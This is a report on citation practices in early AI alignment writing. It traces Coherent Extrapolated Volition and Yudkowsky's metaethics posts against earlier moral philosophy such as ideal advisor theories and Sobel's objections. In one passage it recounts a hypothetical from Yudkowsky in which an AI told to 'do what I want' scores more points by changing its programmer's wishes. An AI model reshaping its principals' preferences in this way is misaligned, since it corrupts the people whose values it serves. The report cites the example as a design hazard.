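# Blog posts, reports and journal papers: how early AI alignment researchers cited earlier work

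## The two institutes, their ways of publishing, and the question

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Two small organisations gave the field much of its early vocabulary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published most of its early work on blogs and its own website. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford's philosophy faculty from 2005 to 2024, published largely in journals, books and numbered reports. Both took up questions that philosophers had already written about at length, such as what is good for a person and what a rational agent should choose. Critics have complained that alignment writers worked on these questions from scratch and gave little credit to earlier writers. Even if the complaint is fair, it is unclear whether informal publishing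 caused the neglect or mainly made it easier to see.

### Two institutes and a shared blog

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in January 2013 to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought MIRI's annual conference (MIRI, 2013). According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematical research that same year under Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director from 2011 to 2015. Nate Soares succeeded him.

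MIRI was funded by donations, some of them from readers. The *Timeline of the rationality community* records that when MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first heard of it, four named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement, later gave far larger sums, more than $14.7 million by July 2022. Open Philanthropy made one of these grants, $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

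Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had endowed the Martin School, a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the closing report by one of FHI's first researchers, puts the school's share of the institute's funding up to 2016 at 60 per cent. The insurer Amlin and private donors supplied 20 per cent each. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder here too, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The staff grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom to around 40 people, including Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, and Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired in 2011 for technical work on AI safety.

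The two groups had common roots and stayed connected. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists (people who hope to radically improve human biology and lifespan). From 2000, Yudkowsky ran SL4, a mailing list on much the same subjects. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI with Bostrom. Later, Armstrong joined Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benja Fallenstein in writing a workshop paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it.

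They also shared a blog. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, and a notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), describes it as part of FHI. According to the blog's *About* page, most of the posts came from Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who was also a research associate at FHI. But an early snapshot of the site lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom, Sandberg and several academic philosophers, such as Michael Huemer and Guy Kahane.

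Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, his connected posts of 2006 to 2009 on reasoning, value and AI, on Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he moved to a new forum, LessWrong, and *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes how these posts became its initial content. Other people could post from March. FHI was an affiliate of both sites, according to LessWrong's page on the institute. According to LessWrong's history page, Yudkowsky had grown frustrated with how people reasoned on SL4 and turned to teaching the skills he thought AI safety research required. Someone who writes to train newcomers has less reason to cite earlier work than someone who writes for specialists.

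### Who checks the citations

A message to a mailing list such as SL4 reaches subscribers as soon as its author sends it. Only the subscribers who reply can point out a missing citation, and they tend to have read the same things as the author.

A blog post reaches a wider public and usually has links instead of a reference list. On LessWrong, readers voted posts up and down, and editors promoted some of them. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong* page lists the editors' criteria as new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. They do not include credit to earlier work. A commenter could supply a missing name, but the author did not have to change the post. In blog-first publishing, where an idea appears first and sometimes only as a post, citation therefore depends on the author's habits.

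A self-published report looks more like scholarship than a blog post does. It may have an abstract, numbered sections and a full reference list, but the institute that issues it decides whether to publish it, without outside referees. FHI numbered its reports, so the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a brain into software) is Technical Report 2008-3. MIRI also issued its own reports and books. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) has a title page, a publisher and an ISBN, but its core is a blog debate from late 2008, and its publisher is MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer. Colleagues may well check the references in such a work, but nobody outside the institute is required to.

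A preprint is a manuscript that its author posts on a public server, such as arXiv, before peer review or without it. Moderators screen submissions but do not review the argument or the bibliography. Much safety research still appeared first in preprints and forum posts in 2025, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

Unlike all of these, refereed publication has an editor who sends the manuscript to outside experts. They can ask the author to cite and answer earlier work, and can advise rejection if the author refuses. Whether they do so depends on who they are. A computer scientist who referees an alignment paper for an AI workshop may know no more moral philosophy than its author. Referees may also lack time. According to Transformer, so many overworked reviewers in machine learning now hand the reviewing to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, has condemned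 the practice in its ethics statement.

Other kinds of outside checking also appear to be rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to make a system fail) of its central claim. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person coded the papers. The study also measured whether anyone had tested a result, not whether its author had credited earlier work. It does suggest that other forms of scrutiny would not often reveal a missing precedent.

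### The charge, and what counts as neglect

In *Rat Traps*, the essayist Sheon Han uses the word "columbusing" for the rediscovery of ideas that academics have long known. The essay is about the "rationalist" blogs that grew up around LessWrong. Han calls the best of these writers good retailers of knowledge, despite the temptation to dismiss them as columbusers. Han is more critical of Yudkowsky, saying that his way of reasoning aloud, step by step, can produce something unexpected or lead him to "reinvent the wheel". Han's example is a post on universal basic income in which Yudkowsky builds an imaginary country and hardly touches the research. Han also describes a closed loop of citation, in which rationalist blogs draw on one another and on the Sequences.

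None of this is about moral philosophy in particular, and one post on welfare policy cannot establish how Yudkowsky treated ethics. But the same charge recurs in other disciplines. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, make it against newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. These researchers say the newcomers bypass mainstream academic venues and therefore "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The claim that bypassing those venues causes the reinvention most needs testing.

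In moral philosophy and decision theory, the charge is that alignment writers put forward positions that philosophers had already published, without saying so. Assessing this charge requires a standard for what an author ought to have cited. This report uses "precedent" to mean an earlier published work that makes the same claim or uses the same method. Suppose a blogger proposes that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more. An earlier philosophy paper that defines a person's good in those terms is a precedent. A paper that concludes only that people's present wishes are a poor guide to their good may not be, since many different arguments lead to that conclusion.

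An author's treatment of a precedent ranges from omission to mention to engagement. Omission means not citing it. Mention means citing it without discussion, for example in a string of names. Engagement means using the earlier argument or answering it. A long bibliography can consist entirely of mentions, and a post with no bibliography can engage closely with one philosopher named in the text.

An author may also omit earlier work for quite different reasons. They may not know it, they may want to save space or look original, or they may consider it irrelevant, perhaps because a philosopher's theory of value seems of little use to someone who has to specify a program. The reference list looks the same in each case, so finding the reason takes other evidence. An author who had already cited the work, or had replied to a reader's comment naming it, must have known about it. The reason can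 change over time. Some people develop a position first and look for similar ones afterwards, so they may omit a work from the first version because they don't know it and from the next because they judge it irrelevant.

These distinctions affect what a referee could have achieved. One line in a referee's report may be enough for an author who didn't know about the philosophy, but an author who thinks it irrelevant can add the reference without changing the argument.

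### What each explanation predicts

According to the causal hypothesis, informal publishing led to the neglect of relevant philosophy because nobody with the power to refuse publication was there to ask for the missing citations. If that is right, the same author should cite less of this philosophy in posts than in papers, and an idea that first appears in a post should gain the missing citations when it becomes a refereed paper. It should gain fewer in a self-published report, which has no outside referee.

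The visibility hypothesis holds that the neglect would have occurred anyway, and that blogs mainly exposed it. If so, the same authors should also omit earlier work from their refereed papers, and scholars in fields with a long tradition of refereeing should overlook earlier work too. Blogs would still look worse because anyone can read a post and the complaint underneath it, whereas referees' reports and rejected drafts normally stay private. However, the gaps that referees repaired weaken this argument, because they show refereeing correcting the neglect as well as hiding it.

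The evidence could fall between the two. Papers might name more philosophers than posts do but respond to no more of their arguments, in which case refereeing would have improved how credit was given without changing the reasoning much. Timing also complicates the comparison, because papers tend to come after posts. An author may cite more in the later version only because they or a co-author had read more in the meantime.

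Comparing how much philosophy MIRI and FHI cited cannot show whether format made the difference, because the institutes also differed in training and employer. Bostrom and Ord had doctorates in philosophy, while Yudkowsky, as Han notes, dropped out of high school and taught himself. FHI sat inside a faculty whose "currency", a former assistant director told Ough, was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, and its early researchers felt bound to write what other academics would recognise. MIRI answered to donors, and in 2011 its circle was still debating whether publishing in journals was worth the effort. If FHI's researchers cited more philosophers, their education, their employer's expectations or the referees could explain it.

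Comparisons are more informative when they hold one of these things fixed, for example by following a single author across formats or a single idea from its first post to its last published version. The overlap between the institutes makes this easier, because it led trained philosophers to write on a blog and a self-taught writer to publish in academic volumes.

For each work, this report gives the date, the format, the total number of references, the number that go to the relevant philosophy, and the number of self-citations. The date is that of the version counted, since versions may have different bibliographies. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute's closing page lists *Racing to the precipice*, a model of competition between AI developers, under 2013, while Sandberg cites the 2016 journal version. Relevant philosophy means philosophers' work on the particular claim at issue,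 so a citation of Bostrom on the dangers of AI counts toward the total but not as moral theory. A self-citation is a reference to earlier work by any of the authors.

The counts cover only reference lists that anyone can open in full. Many posts have no list, so their grades are based on the names and links in the text, without a count. All counts were made directly from the reference lists, and none come from an earlier study.

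## Coherent Extrapolated Volition: a 2004 web paper and its later academic versions

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for what goal to give an AI far more capable than its makers. He published it through MIRI in 2004, and over the next ten years other writers restated it in more academic forms. Philosophers had been proposing similar accounts of what is good for a person since at least 1874. The versions of CEV show when this philosophy entered the discussion, who introduced it, and whether it changed anything besides the references.

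### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he chose box A.

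The question gets harder when Fred has to say how an AI should behave. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, some of it on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become. Yudkowsky therefore grades extrapolations by "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now, "spread", which is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle", which is how much Fred's wishes contradict one another.

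CEV extends this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had grown up more in each other's company. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, though a strong, settled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. CEV would be only a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with a quite different system. This was a large part of its appeal for Yudkowsky. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and the programmers of an AI could be just as wrong about something today, so he did not want them to build their own moral principles into it permanently.

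### What the essay cites

The essay has no reference list. Yudkowsky mentions two works of science fiction as warnings and credits a third, Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, with starting him thinking about volition. He links to two of the institute's own pages and to several on the wiki of the SL4 mailing list. He names no moral philosopher and omits earlier philosophical work on what people would want if they knew more.

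Yudkowsky probably did not know most of that philosophy. He credited a novel with an idea, so he had little reason to hide a philosopher's influence. He also recalls that when he first worked on the problem, he knew the mathematics but not the standard names, so he made up his own. But he also thought moral argument distracted from the technical work, and he might have left the philosophers out even if he had read them. He announced that anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what CEV would decide must first donate to the institute, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for an unlimited pass, though pointing out problems with the proposal stayed free.

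### The paper Muehlhauser would have written

In March 2011 Muehlhauser, who was not yet MIRI's executive director, used Yudkowsky's essay in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* to show what a journal would expect. He did not blame Yudkowsky for the style, since Yudkowsky had not written it for a journal. He imagined the two of them writing the paper together in 2004.

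The imagined version would have started with existing work on how to give machines ethical goals. Muehlhauser estimated that only about two dozen such works existed in 2004, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics", few enough for two authors to read in full. Moral philosophy would have taken longer. Philosophers already discussed what Yudkowsky called volition as "informed desires", or what an agent would want if fully informed, and Muehlhauser described the literature on it as huge. He named a paper by the philosopher David Sobel as one of the major ones. The imagined version would have replaced "volition" with one of the existing terms, and "spread" and "muddle" with "uncertainty" and "inconsistency".

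Changes like these would have given credit and helped philosophers follow the paper without altering what it proposed. Muehlhauser's complaint about "extrapolation" is more serious. He thought Yudkowsky used the word for two operations that philosophers keep separate. One corrects a mistaken choice of means. Fred wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means to it, so telling him where the diamond is changes his choice but not his end. The other changes the ends themselves, as when people grow up under different influences and come to care about different things.

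This difference matters to anyone who claims that an AI is acting on Fred's behalf. Fred can check the first kind of correction by opening the box, and he can judge it by his own wish for a diamond. If his ends change, he no longer has that standard, and someone has to explain why his later wishes should count for more than his present ones. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky follows the hope, finds that the later Fred would be horrified by the killing, and excludes it from Fred's volition. He has to choose which of Fred's desires should govern the others, and he can't settle that by learning more facts about Steve.

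Yudkowsky partly recognized the difference. He listed knowing more and becoming a better person as separate parts of CEV, and his measure of distance placed the diamond close to Fred's present wishes and the case of Steve further off. He also suggested that if people could routinely modify themselves, they would regard regret after a change of character much like regret at opening the wrong box. Much of the proposal depends on this analogy, but he gave it only two sentences. If he had started from the philosophers' distinction between means and ends, he would probably have seen that the analogy needed defending. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky later agreed that the distinction was useful but said the essay did not go into enough detail to need it. That is hard to accept, because the essay's opening example concerns means and its hardest cases concern ends. Omitting the distinction made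 the essay somewhat less clear, though not by as much as Muehlhauser's charge of blending two concepts implies.

It also wasted readers' time. Muehlhauser had tried to read the essay several times and given up, confused by this point. Another commenter looked up the philosophers' terms and found that some of the objections they had come up with against CEV were standard objections to theories of informed preference. A single citation in 2004 would have saved the commenter from working them out again. Muehlhauser did not know whether CEV could answer them.

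The philosophers' writing could also be an obstacle. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that his essay needed rewriting. But he had opened Sobel's paper hoping to learn how to extrapolate a volition, and he stopped after a couple of pages because he found it unreadable. Muehlhauser conceded that this was wise. Yudkowsky then proposed ignoring anything philosophers wrote for each other rather than for the public or for competent AI researchers. By then he knew the literature existed, so if he had left Sobel out of a new version, it would have been because he thought the literature was of little use.

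### Ideal advisors

By then, an academic restatement already existed. Tarleton's 2010 report, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, presented CEV as a contribution to the field that tries to make intelligent machines act in ways that benefit people. Its abstract cites Yudkowsky's essay and a 2007 work on artificial moral agents by "Wallach & Collin", presumably a slip for Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The report placed CEV among other proposals for ethical machines, which was the first part of what Muehlhauser would ask for a year later. But the closest precedents were in moral philosophy, and Muehlhauser and Helm turned to them in a chapter for a Springer volume, recommending that machine ethics draw on "ideal preference" theories of value.

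Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) made the full comparison in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. They published it first as a LessWrong post, where Williamson went by the name crazy88, and then in a citable version on MIRI's website. Several philosophers had concluded that something is good for a person if an ideal version of that person, fully informed and perfectly rational, would advise the actual person to pursue it. The philosopher Connie Rosati calls such views ideal advisor theories. Muehlhauser and Williamson introduce them by explaining why two simpler theories fail. The first is that whatever a person desires is good for them, but someone who wants to drink from a glass may not know that it contains bleach. The second is that a person's good is what they would desire if fully informed, but a person going to the cinema needs to look up the times, and a fully informed version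 of them would have no wish to.

Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea through Peter Railton (1986), John Harsanyi (1982) and John Rawls (1971) back to Henry Sidgwick (1874). Railton's version is especially close to Yudkowsky's. He identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they had full information about their situation and reasoned without error. This is a precedent for CEV's step from what Fred chooses to what a better Fred would want for him, but not for combining the extrapolated wishes of all humanity or handing the result to an AI.

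Muehlhauser and Williamson also note that ideal advisor theories and CEV have different purposes. An ideal advisor theory defines what it is for something to be good for someone, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a way for an AI to find out what is good for people, and it can tolerate some error. They call the first project metaphysical and the second epistemic. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore differs from Railton's theory. He apparently developed it independently, but philosophers had already explored the method's weaknesses in detail.

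The LessWrong version has no reference list, so the counts here are based on its author-date citations. Muehlhauser and Williamson cite 18 works in the text and notes, including one self-citation. Twelve are relevant philosophy, if one counts the economist Harsanyi's work on moral theory. Nine of those twelve were published before 2004.

### Sobel's objections and the parliament

Most of the twelve are only mentioned, but Sobel's arguments are discussed. His four objections date from 1994, ten years before Yudkowsky's essay. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, and so would that of their ideal version. There would then be a series of advisors rather than one, they might disagree, and choosing one would be arbitrary.

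His next two objections assume that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can bias their experience of another. An ideal advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone who suddenly remembered so many lives could judge them fairly, or even stay sane. Lastly, he argued that an advisor used to a far better existence might decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

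Muehlhauser and Williamson respond with a parliament, adapted from a 2009 proposal by Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of a person that start from different times and develop along different paths, and some of these versions then vote and trade with one another. Voting settles disagreements between advisors, and nobody has to live several lives and forget them, so three of the four objections no longer apply directly, though the fourth may stand. They admit that the parliament creates new problems, since no member has lived every life and random selection might give the vote to versions that had gone mad. Detailed simulations might also be people in their own right, a worry Yudkowsky raised in 2004.

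Here the cited philosophy shaped the argument. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out the range of possible results and leave options open where they diverged, but he gave no procedure for settling a disagreement between two extrapolated versions of one person. Muehlhauser and Williamson took up Sobel's objection, which required them to supply such a procedure. They offered it as one possible model and did not claim to have solved the problem.

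*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* also gave Yudkowsky a readable summary of Sobel's paper, which he had given up on, and he replied in the comments. He accepted the parliament as the best available answer to the first objection. On the need to live a life before judging it, he pointed out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he would not want an AI to give him some for that reason. In response to the last objection, he noted that people typically feel losses at least twice as strongly as equal gains, so an advisor who compared the actual person's life with its own would see a terrible loss. But such judgements also lead people into inconsistent choices, so an AI would have to remove them to get a coherent set of preferences, and Yudkowsky thought the advice to die would probably disappear with them. He admitted that he did not know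 how to build a process that cares about conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

Yudkowsky's description of CEV had also become clearer. The AI would separate a person's final values from their factual beliefs and replace the beliefs with its own, better ones, which resolves the glass of bleach example. This is close to the distinction Muehlhauser had asked for in 2011, but Yudkowsky had already used it on Overcoming Bias in 2007, so it may not have been a response to Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky added that better information would not be enough, because human decisions are too messy to yield coherent values so easily. One commenter doubted that CEV would work by simulating people and improving their minds. If it didn't, Sobel's arguments about idealised humans might not apply to it.

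### A book and a reference site

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) brought CEV to a much larger readership, though the counts exclude it because it is a commercial book. Bostrom treats CEV as the main example of what he calls indirect normativity, which means having an AI work out what to value instead of giving it a finished list. He briefly compares CEV with ideal observer theories, which define the good or the right by the judgements of a perfectly informed and impartial observer, and adds that CEV need not be a moral theory at all. The comparison does not change Yudkowsky's proposal.

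Bostrom's chapter was influenced more by another philosophical question, whether doing what is morally right might differ from doing what people would want. He takes seriously the possibility of moral truths that do not depend on human wishes, and so proposes new alternatives to CEV. In one, the AI does whatever is morally right. In another, it follows humanity's extrapolated wishes, but only through morally permissible actions.

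Yudkowsky later restated the idea on two separate Arbital pages. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* treats CEV as a target for AI design, and *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats extrapolated volition as a moral theory. This split is similar to Muehlhauser and Williamson's distinction between finding out what is good and defining it. The main practical change was that Yudkowsky now advised against attempting CEV with the first advanced AI anyone builds because it is too complicated, a reason unrelated to moral philosophy.

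### What the dates rule out

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in May 2004, two and a half years before Overcoming Bias opened, so blogging cannot have caused its omissions, but other kinds of informal publishing might have. MIRI published the essay itself, as it had published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* three years earlier, so nobody could delay publication until he had read Railton. The people who questioned him about the essay were largely SL4 subscribers who shared his interests.

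The later versions fit the causal hypothesis poorly, because the closest engagement with Sobel appeared on a forum and then in a self-published report, with no referee to ask for it. The main difference was that Muehlhauser had read the philosophers and Yudkowsky, in 2004, apparently had not. Muehlhauser also wanted academics to take MIRI seriously, so journal standards may have influenced him anyway. A referee in 2004 could have named Sobel seven years before Muehlhauser did, but Yudkowsky might still not have found him useful.

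## One author in two formats: Yudkowsky's blog posts and his formal papers

While Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences, he wrote chapters for an academic volume, so his work lets us test the causal hypothesis with a single author. But his citation practice also varied within the blog. He often named the scientists whose results he was explaining, yet he cited no scholarly work in two of his main posts on human value and morality.

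### Posts on science

Yudkowsky opens the blog post *An Alien God* (Yudkowsky, 2007) with the biologist Jacques Monod's remark that everybody thinks they understand the theory of evolution. He then turns to William Paley, who argued that anyone who finds a watch in the desert can infer a watchmaker. Another post in the series begins by quoting John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who distinguish "adaptation-executers" from "fitness-maximizers". People eat cookies because their ancestors did well by liking sugar, not because they have worked out that a cookie will bring them more descendants. Yudkowsky also answered Tooby and Cosmides in a formal paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

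His posts on cognitive bias, meaning systematic errors in human judgement, also draw openly on other people's experiments. One is titled *Asch's Conformity Experiment*, after the psychologist Solomon Asch. He credited some philosophers too. He said that one of his posts on truth follows Alfred Tarski and that another, on beliefs that make no predictions, follows Charles Sanders Peirce. So he did not present everything on the blog as his own discovery.

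### A thousand shards of desire

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007), posted on 13 November, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection, which favours only genes that leave more copies, produced people who use condoms. A creature could in principle want only more copies of its genes. It would not need hunger, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it would give up sweets once they harmed its chances of reproducing. But it would need a detailed theory of what leads to reproductive success, and biologists only began to work one out in the last century.

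Natural selection also can't redesign a brain from scratch. For millions of years it had given animals rewards, such as the taste of an apple, that came soon after an action and were only distantly connected with having offspring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. People therefore want sugar, sex, status and music whether or not these lead to children. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

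Stuart Armstrong, who later joined FHI, commented that the argument would explain why formal moral systems either become hideously complicated or miss important parts of morality. Yudkowsky had not spelled this out, and he congratulated Armstrong on finding the "hidden subtext". Philosophers had debated value pluralism, the view that several different things are good in themselves, long before 2007, but Yudkowsky mentions none of these philosophers. The only book he names is *The Mote in God's Eye*, a science fiction novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, and a commenter traced the word "godshatter" to another novel, by Vernor Vinge. A later version, edited for a book of the Sequences, omits a reference to the previous day's post but adds no sources.

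Yudkowsky wrote the series to be read in order, so anyone who judges this post by itself will underestimate how much he credited. The biological half of the argument builds on the distinction he quoted from Tooby and Cosmides. He gives readers no similar pointer to earlier work for the half about moral systems.

Readers suggested earlier work in the comments, apparently within days, since they were still addressing one another as readers of Overcoming Bias. One linked to a paper by Bostrom on the future of human evolution. Another told Yudkowsky to save himself time by reading the *Principia Cybernetica Web*, an online philosophy project. Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered either suggestion, though he replied to Armstrong, recommended four textbooks to someone who wanted to hear about AI, and told a third reader why a future of obsessive replicators horrified him. His silence is weak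 evidence that he neglected earlier work. The reader who linked to Bostrom's paper was answering a question about whether fitness-maximizers would eventually take over, not about how many things people value. The other reader recommended an entire website without saying which part of it Yudkowsky was repeating.

### Toby Ord in the comments

Yudkowsky's posts on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether there are moral facts, drew a more useful response. The series culminated in *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) on 29 July 2008. He argued that when people call an act right, they are referring to a huge fixed computation that includes their values and the arguments that would change those values if they heard them. They cannot write this computation out, but it stays the same when their wishes change, so wanting to kill someone does not make the killing right.

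The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the usual word for what Yudkowsky called "metamorality" is "metaethics". Yudkowsky adopted the standard term, though he said it still sounded wrong to him. Other readers objected that two people might have different computations and so mean different things by "right". Yudkowsky added a section to the post in which he admitted that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind, but hoped that humans would largely agree.

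Ord also summarised Yudkowsky's view: perhaps "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed, which includes knowing the relevant facts and the best philosophical arguments. This is close to the ideal advisor theories that Muehlhauser and Williamson later compared with CEV. Ord did not name Railton or anyone else, but a moral philosopher would recognise the view in this form.

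Yudkowsky rejected the summary on 8 August in a new post, *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagines an AI instructed to "Do what I want". In effect, it scores one point for each item its programmer weakly wants and two for each item the programmer strongly wants. If the programmer weakly wants something scarce, supplying 20 of them scores 20 points. But if the AI alters the programmer to strongly want iron atoms, which are stable and easy to supply, it can supply 30 and score 60, so it has a reason to make the change. Forbidding it to modify the programmer doesn't solve the problem, because even talking to people changes them.

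He then compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is designed to work out what 2 + 3 is. The second is designed to work out what it will display, so any number it displays is automatically correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first. When they ask what they should do, they are asking something like how to keep their friends from harm and how everyone can have more fun, along with a thousand other things, rather than what they will end up wanting.

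Ord replied that he could see why the question had to stay fixed, but not where it came from. He argued that if a person's question consists of what they would want after hearing all the best evidence and arguments, then the theory relies on full information again. And if their preferences change later, either they meant something different by "should" before the change, or they were wrong before or after it. Yudkowsky responded to this point in the same thread.

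This exchange was much like refereeing, but faster than at most journals. Within about ten days Ord, a philosopher, had read the main post, offered Yudkowsky a summary of it and received a long written answer, in which he then found a gap. But Ord did not ask for references, and Yudkowsky supplied none. The new post quotes Ord's comment, but neither it nor the edited version in the later book cites any published work.

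Other commenters named the position. Allan Crossman quoted Wikipedia's definition of moral relativism, the view that there is no universal standard for judging moral claims, and thought it fitted Yudkowsky's theory. Another commenter agreed and gave the more technical term, moral anti-realism. Neither cited a book, but Yudkowsky could have used these terms to find earlier work on his problem without a university library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, which was free online by the summer of 2007, introduces the subject with questions such as whether moral standards are culturally relative and how moral facts relate to human psychology and happiness.

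Looking up those names would have led him to the standard objections. A commenter later gave an example in which Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it is not. If Bob's "wrong" refers to his fixed computation and Sally's refers to hers, both may be correct, and they are not contradicting each other, although they plainly think they are. Yudkowsky's hope that people share most of their computation reduces the problem but does not remove it, because he still needs an argument that they do.

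Yudkowsky did eventually acknowledge one comparison with academic philosophy, which counts as a mention in this report's terms. In a later post, *By Which It May Be Judged*, he reports that "multiple philosophers" had found his view similar to rigid designation. A rigid term refers to the same thing in every hypothetical situation. "George Washington" is rigid, but "the first person to climb Everest" is not, because someone else might have climbed it first. Yudkowsky says he does not see the similarity and asks his commenters how to deal with people who keep raising it.

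### The chapters of 2008 and the paper of 2011

Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. One is about cognitive biases that could distort judgement of such risks, and the other is about AI. Neither chapter is a good test of whether Yudkowsky failed to cite moral philosophers. A chapter on biases ought to cite psychologists, and a long list of them would only confirm that he credited psychology in books as he did on the blog.

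The chapters did give other researchers something formal to cite. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 2008 work by Yudkowsky, presumably the AI chapter, for the claim that an AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous. It is one of nine references for that claim, alongside works by Posner, Chalmers and Bostrom. This is also only a mention, with no discussion of the work's argument.

His 2011 conference paper on complex value systems is a better test of whether the format affected his citations, because it returns to the subject of *Thou Art Godshatter*. If he credited philosophers there for the idea that people value many different things, either the format or three more years of reading made a difference. If he did not, the conference's reviewers did not get him to correct the omission. The dispute over his sources the following year was mainly about the Sequences, not this comparison. The evidence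 here on how he treated moral philosophy also comes from his posts, so it cannot show whether he would have cited more of it in a formal paper.

### Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director when he published *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (Muehlhauser, 2012) on 15 September 2012. He thought the Sequences agreed closely with academic work, but that readers could not tell because Yudkowsky cited few sources and preferred to work out much of philosophy on his own. As a result, readers might think the community's views more eccentric than they were or credit Yudkowsky with other people's ideas, and they would have trouble finding the related research. Muehlhauser doubted that Yudkowsky should have spent his time tracking down references, but he himself already knew many of them and could list them with little effort.

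Muehlhauser sorted the Sequences into three classes. The first contains posts with an obvious academic background, including those on evolution, quantum physics and probability, along with 16 on cognitive bias. The second contains posts whose background a reader could easily miss. It includes the posts on metaethics, which he said include dozens of smaller points that philosophers had already discussed. He thought their theory had much in common with those of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, and faced some of the same criticism, such as Sobel's. He also put *Thou Art Godshatter* in this class.

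The third class is for academic work that Muehlhauser believed Yudkowsky had not come across when writing. It includes a decision theory by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and much of Bayesian epistemology, the study of how probability should govern belief. The heading does not quite fit Muehlhauser's examples on machine ethics and the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself. He divided those into works Yudkowsky had cited, works he had not cited but had probably read, and works he had probably never read. I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion is in the first group, and his 1970 paper on it is in the last.

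Muehlhauser, who worked with Yudkowsky, evidently thought that ignorance explained many of the omissions but not all. He thought Yudkowsky had probably read some of the uncited works, those by Marvin Minsky, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hans Moravec and Bostrom, who all wrote about AI or its future. Muehlhauser was guessing at what Yudkowsky had read, but if he was right, Yudkowsky's informal writing did not always credit earlier work he knew, even in his own field.

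The list also can't establish what share of the Sequences was new, only that particular parts resemble earlier work. When a commenter asked which parts had no academic precedent that Muehlhauser could find, he replied that he hadn't looked very hard and had picked from the works he already knew.

### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky objected at length in the comments. He agreed that the posts on evolution, biases and the physics of quantum mechanics are not original, but said he hadn't presented them as original, since he cited his sources or quoted them by name. He also said he had never met anyone who thought the Sequences were more original than they are.

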